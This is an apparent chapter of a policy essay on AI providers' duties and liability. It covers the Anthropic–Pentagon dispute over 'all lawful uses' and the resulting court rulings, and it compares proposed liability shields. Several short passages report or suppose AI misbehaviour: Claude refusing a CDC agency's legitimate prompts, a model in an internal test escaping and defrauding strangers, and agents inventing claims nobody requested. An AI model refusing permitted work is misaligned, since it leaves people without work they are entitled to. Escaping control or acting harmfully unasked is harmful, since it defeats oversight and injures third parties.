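A provider could argue that a duty to serve would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to express things it doesn't believe. This argument is weak against rules on prices and response times, which don't affect what the model writes. It would be much stronger against a duty to answer every lawful request, because the government would then be requiring a company to produce, for instance, propaganda that its staff find repellent. So the proposals that would most help users whose requests are refused are also the most likely to fail in court.

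### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. This account comes mainly from the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

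Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he wrote that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

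The Pentagon held that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objected that Anthropic had offered an exception procedure that required officials to call the company in real time. He also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier of vital technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

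The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that was true, the disagreement was more about who could rule out those uses than about whether Claude would be used for them.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said he would otherwise either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created with hostile suppliers in mind, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act this way would have amounted to a duty to serve, though only the government. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

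On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and prohibited military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal decision followed on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

#### The two court rulings

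Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and had not given it a chance to respond first. The statute in her case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. She noted that by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, the government had treated Claude as essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with treating its maker as a saboteur. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

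The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The act covers the risk that anyone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive doesn't matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). He also found no illegal retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's public statements.

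Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive conduct, as the words around it do, and warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it dislikes.

As part of the evidence that Claude might fail the Pentagon, Katsas cited its refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Lin described what seems to be the same episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. It refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Her account suggests that the refusals came from a minor mistake about which version to supply, but it also confirms that safeguards for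 the general public can obstruct a legitimate specialist.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

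Neither court held that Anthropic had to serve the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. But if the September ruling stands, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks risks losing defence contractors as customers, however good its reasons. That risk gives providers a commercial incentive to offer the government something closer to a purely loyal assistant.

### How much the law leaves open

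Limiting AI to "lawful" uses restricts less than it seems to. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but points out that "mass surveillance" isn't a category in American law. It includes clearly illegal practices, such as collecting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants, and clearly legal ones, such as filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon's door and comparing their faces with photos of known terrorists. He knows of no law against filming car traffic from satellites or aircraft. He also asks about buying records of purchases and banking transactions in bulk, probably without a court approving each acquisition.

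Wittes infers that Anthropic wanted to exclude some lawful surveillance, since the Pentagon was already offering to exclude unlawful surveillance. He complains that the company hasn't explained which kinds. Read broadly, its exclusion could stop the Pentagon from analysing vaccination patterns, or from studying where Americans live in an area it is considering bombing. He suggests excluding only the covert collection of bulk data on Americans without a warrant or similar legal process, whether or not that collection is legal.

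The exclusion on weapons has a different problem, which is that lethal autonomous weapons have no agreed definition. Wittes suspects the dispute was largely hypothetical, because the American military doesn't currently use fully autonomous weapons. He wonders whether Anthropic would really object to Claude's use in more autonomous missile defence, which targets machines but regularly kills people through falling debris.

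### Who should decide

A provider that permits every lawful use lets legislators and the people who interpret their laws decide what its model may do, instead of deciding that itself by refusing some lawful uses.

As O'Keefe and colleagues argue, democratically made law is a more legitimate limit than a company's own views, and nobody elected Amodei. Anthropic can also revise its exclusions whenever it likes. Its rules for the Pentagon's suppliers already permitted offensive cyber operations and other activities that its commercial rules restricted. Different customers may need different rules, but a company that writes them privately exercises considerable power over what its customers can do.

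The argument for relying on the law is strongest when the customer is a private person. Walter, the seller of sugar water, can't decide for himself whether his advertising is legal, but a government department often can decide whether its own actions are, at least at first. Suppose an intelligence agency buys location data from mobile apps and wants a model to list everyone who regularly attends a certain mosque. Its own lawyers conclude that buying the data requires no warrant. The people on the list never find out, so none of them sues. Because no judge reviews the lawyers' conclusion, "all lawful uses" in practice means all the uses that the customer's lawyers approve.

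A company's refusal provides a second check in such cases, much as a human official might refuse an order. It can also reflect knowledge that lawyers don't have. Anthropic trained Claude and has tested where it fails, so the company's doubts about autonomous weapons deserve attention even from people who think it should have no opinion on war. Its objection to surveillance depends less on technical knowledge than on the belief that the law is out of date, and legislators are better placed to judge that.

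Anthropic's check on the Pentagon was also weaker than Hegseth's word "veto" suggests. Judge Lin found that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, Anthropic couldn't see its prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The two exclusions were only promises in a contract, so Anthropic was restricting a use without monitoring anybody. The Pentagon could also use other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many, none of which had raised such concerns.

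Competition makes a company's refusal less dangerous but also less effective as a check. If there were only one capable provider, its refusal would be a veto, and the case for a duty to serve would be strongest. Congress could settle the two disputed uses without imposing such a duty. If it made them illegal, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them, whichever company supplied the model.

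## Liability shields for AI developers and what they ask in return

No American statute specifically shields an AI developer (the company that trains a model and often also provides it) from liability for what users do with the model. Courts might extend an older protection to developers, but that could take years, and the rulings on Meta's advertising software suggest that developers could lose. Some politicians and scholars want legislatures to settle the matter instead. Their plans differ most in what a developer would have to do in return for protection.

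### The White House's clause

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of recommendations to Congress dated March 20, ends with a one-sentence recommendation that states should not penalise AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The White House added no definitions or exceptions.

Protection under Section 230 depends on who supplied the information, whereas protection under the White House's clause depends on who broke the law. If an assistant adds a false claim to a swindler's advertisement, Section 230 probably wouldn't protect the developer, but the clause probably would, because the swindler is a third party who committed fraud with the model. If a chatbot repeats a libel from someone's blog to a user who asked an innocent question, Section 230 might protect the developer, but it's doubtful that the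 clause would, since the blogger's wrong didn't involve the model.

Tran (2026) points out in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the clause would let Congress avoid deciding whether Section 230 covers AI output. Developers have also avoided the question. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company won on ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230.

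### The gunmakers' statute

*Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) compares the clause to both Section 230 and the 2005 statute that protects gunmakers. The gunmakers' statute is the closer match. Cities and victims of shootings had been suing the industry since the 1990s, and Congress responded with the *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (U.S. Code), which bars most such lawsuits from state and federal courts and required judges to dismiss those already pending. The ban covers actions for damages, injunctions, fines and other relief that result from "criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product, according to USLegal's *Qualified Civil Liability Action Law and Legal Definition*.

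But the statute has several exceptions. A victim can still sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it. The exception for knowingly breaking the law did not help Mexico, but it also covers laws on marketing guns. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it to sue Remington over its rifle advertising, and the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. The Office of Senator Curtis' *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would rewrite the definitions to stop what it calls frivolous lawsuits.

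The White House's clause has no such exceptions. If Congress copied the exception about sellers into an AI statute, a provider that sold its service directly to users could be liable for continuing to serve a user who had described an attack he was planning. The provider would have a reason to notice such users and cut them off, even under a law meant to protect it.

Using the gunmakers' statute as a model for AI has the same weakness as DogeDesigner's comparison of AI to a pen. A gunmaker can't stop anyone from firing a gun it has sold, but an AI provider can refuse a request, so Congress could reasonably protect gunmakers and not AI providers.

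### What the states would keep

Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws against AI developers and users, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection. States could also decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, or unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it.

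These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the clause on third parties. Suppose a developer's staff read a man's plans for a shooting and do nothing, and a victim's mother sues the company for negligence. Negligence law applies to everyone, so states seemingly keep the power to enforce it. But her claim depends on a third party's unlawful conduct, the murder, so the clause seems to block her claim. The outcome depends largely on whether "penalise" means only fines or also damages. Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) interprets the clause as a shield against private lawsuits, though perhaps not when the model malfunctioned.

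General laws may also protect victims less than they appear to. Just Security observes that chatbot developers deny liability under both of the main ones, product liability and negligence. They argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. If courts accept both arguments, many victims will have very little legal recourse.

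Tran expects the clause to affect state legislatures before it affects courts. California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users in crisis. This is clearly a design duty and would probably survive. A law requiring developers to keep monitoring how people use a model and to adapt its safeguards would be easier to challenge as a penalty for users' behaviour. States might therefore stop writing laws that require providers to police users.

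The strongest objection to the clause is that it imposes no duties on developers in return for protection. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), when Congress has overridden state laws, it has typically replaced them with a substantive federal rule. Telephone companies had a duty to serve, and the FCC regulated them. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard but doesn't make the protection depend on meeting it. One national rule with real duties would also spare developers the expense of following fifty different sets of rules, which the clause's defenders fairly raise as a concern.

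### What Congress did with it

Congress had not enacted the clause by the start of December 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled within a week that he planned to turn the framework into law, according to *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* (Saubestre, 2026). But Republicans were divided. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that two days before the framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft that treated developers' liability differently and would have repealed Section 230.

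On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

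Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. Trahan's office named two California laws that the ban on state rules would apply to, but they concern summaries of training data and watermarks, not who is liable when a user commits a crime.

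*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care has the opposite effect from the White House's clause, because a company that breaches it may be liable for harm its users cause.

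Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The next Congress is therefore unlikely to pass the White House's clause as written.

### Ball's argument from platforms

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, makes a more careful case for a shield in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that AI is becoming a platform technology, like electricity, railways and telephone networks, on which nearly all other activity will depend. American law largely protects the companies that supply such technologies from liability for misuse. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer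 misuses the current. Ball says these industries are some of the most heavily regulated in the country, so the protection isn't a favour to business. Their products have so many uses, he argues, that statutes and regulators can deal with the harms better than lawsuits can. He says that making the companies pay for all misuse would be like charging them for the harms of "civilization itself".

Ball thinks the problem is worse for AI. A company is usually liable only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen, and the misuses of a railway are fairly limited. People use intelligence in everything they do, so it is hard to name a misuse that its supplier could not have foreseen. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, fences it off and sells the water. If the seller were liable for everything anyone did with that intelligence,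 nobody could stay in that business.

He also has practical complaints about lawsuits:

- Victims sue whoever has the most money. Manus, a Chinese AI agent, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue for harm it caused, however little it had contributed.
- Only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries.
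- Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first standards for AI safety, and one bad ruling could set American developers back by months.

The argument about civilisation is convincing against making developers pay for every misuse, but few people propose that. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that Ball criticises, relied on negligence, under which a company pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. By that standard, a seller of the miraculous water would not be liable for most of history's crimes, but he might be liable if he sold a bottle to an ape who had told him he planned to use it to poison his neighbours.

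The water seller also has no further part in what his customers think, so Ball's comparison fits a model that people download and run themselves much better than one that runs on the provider's computers. Ball rightly worries that negligence suits would hurt developers of downloadable models most, because a victim could always argue that keeping control of the model would have been safer.

Ball rejects the division of labour that a purely loyal assistant depends on, in which misuse is left entirely to the police. If people used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he writes, investigators would be overwhelmed, while the developer would have little or no obligation to prevent any of them. He calls it "fundamentally unjust" to put that whole burden on the government and taxpayers.

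### A shield that developers have to earn

His proposal would make the protection conditional. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members yearly. A certified developer would be free from all tort liability for other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could lose its certificate for breaking the standards.

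Developers might choose whichever private body was most lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid careless bodies. The protection would not affect civil rights or consumer protection statutes, or cover harm from a developer's own use of its model, such as an internal test in which the model escapes and defrauds strangers.

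The private bodies would set the standards, so Ball doesn't strictly require developers to police users. But he thinks a governance system should encourage safeguards that include monitoring usage to detect illicit requests and making models resist jailbreaks. A private body that certified an assistant with neither would risk losing its own licence if someone used that assistant for a serious crime. A company selling a purely loyal assistant would probably have to stay outside the system and face lawsuits without the liability shield. Ball's proposal would protect a developer because it had worked to prevent misuse, whereas under *Cox* an internet provider can avoid liability even if it does nothing to discourage copyright infringement.

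California's SB 813, as proposed, would have made a similar bargain by shielding developers from liability if they met third-party standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*.

The most serious objection is that some victims would go uncompensated. A certified developer that was careless, but not *grossly* careless, would keep its protection. If an untraceable swindler used its assistant to take a pensioner's savings, she could recover nothing from him and nothing in tort from the developer. Ball suggests that legislators could end or weaken the protection above some threshold, such as $500 million in damage, but that would help only the victims of a disaster. He could answer that audits prevent some frauds, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. Whether audits would prevent enough fraud to make up for the lost claims depends on how strict the private bodies are,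 and nobody has tried the system yet.

### California's AB 316

California has legislated in the other direction. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Walter's customer, who stopped taking her prescription drugs because his agent told her she could, might sue both Walter and the provider. Under AB 316, neither could use the defense that the agent had acted by itself. Both could still deny that the advice caused her illness, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame each other.

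The law may therefore change very little. Blaming the computer was already a poor defence, and it failed for Air Canada. A provider can still make much the same point by arguing, as the law would allow, that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument will get weaker as developers and governments publish more tests in which agents take harmful actions that nobody requested.

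AB 316 could probably coexist with the White House's clause, since AB 316 doesn't penalise developers for a third party's conduct. A developer might still challenge it as a state regulation of AI development, because it applies only to AI and so isn't a general law.

### Europe's directive on defective products

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats an AI company much like any other manufacturer. Under the directive, toolmakers are liable for defective tools, so the comparison of AI to a tool doesn't spare its maker in the way defenders of neutrality intend. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that anyone was careless.

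A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and, for AI, the effect of any ability to keep learning. Under one recital, which addresses agents almost directly, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer's liability to the victim is also not reduced when a third party's act contributed to the harm.

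The directive makes it easier to sue over complicated technology. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it fails to, they presume the product was defective. They can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although countries may withdraw this defence.

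None of this makes an AI company liable for every crime. If a user deliberately misuses an assistant, the victim still has to show that the assistant should have had better safeguards. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so a customer who lost only the $60 they spent on Walter's tonic could not use it. This is a large gap because fraud is one of the most common ways to misuse AI.

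Bad advice is a harder problem because, under another recital, information is not a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the application time in hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it injured her skin. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. An AI company will surely argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. An injured user's lawyers could reply that the product's function is to answer questions and that, unlike a newspaper, it composes new advice for each user. Courts have not yet settled this question under the new directive.

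### Who answers for what nobody asked for?

| Law or proposal | Who is protected | Against what | On what condition | Protection when an agent does harm unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The White House's clause | AI developers | State penalties for a third party's unlawful conduct | None | Unclear |
| Gunmakers' statute | Makers and sellers of guns, and their trade associations | Most lawsuits over criminal or unlawful misuse | No exception applies | No close counterpart; a victim can sue over a gun that fires because of a defect |
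| Ball's proposal | Certified developers | Tort claims over other people's misuse | Meeting a private body's standards, with yearly audits | Apparently none |
| California's AB 316 | Nobody | Not a shield | Not applicable | None; it bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously |
| EU directive | Nobody, though makers have some defences | Not a shield | Not applicable | None, if a defect caused a kind of harm it covers |

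The White House's clause is "unclear" for unrequested harm because it depends on how the law describes the user. Cooper and his colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block note that the framework addresses human misuse but hardly deals with agents that act with little human control. At first sight, the clause doesn't protect the developer if Walter honestly believes in his tonic and the agent invents a clinical trial, because an agent is not a legal person and so can't be the third party who broke the law.

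But American law often attributes what software does to the person using it. A state could find that Walter had advertised falsely even though he never saw the ad and did not intend to deceive anyone. The developer could then point to Walter as the third party and escape liability for a false claim that its own model generated. Ball's shield carries less of this risk because it covers "misuse", a word that doesn't naturally describe typing "sell this". Congress could remove the risk from the White House's clause by shielding developers only from liability for harm that the user intended.
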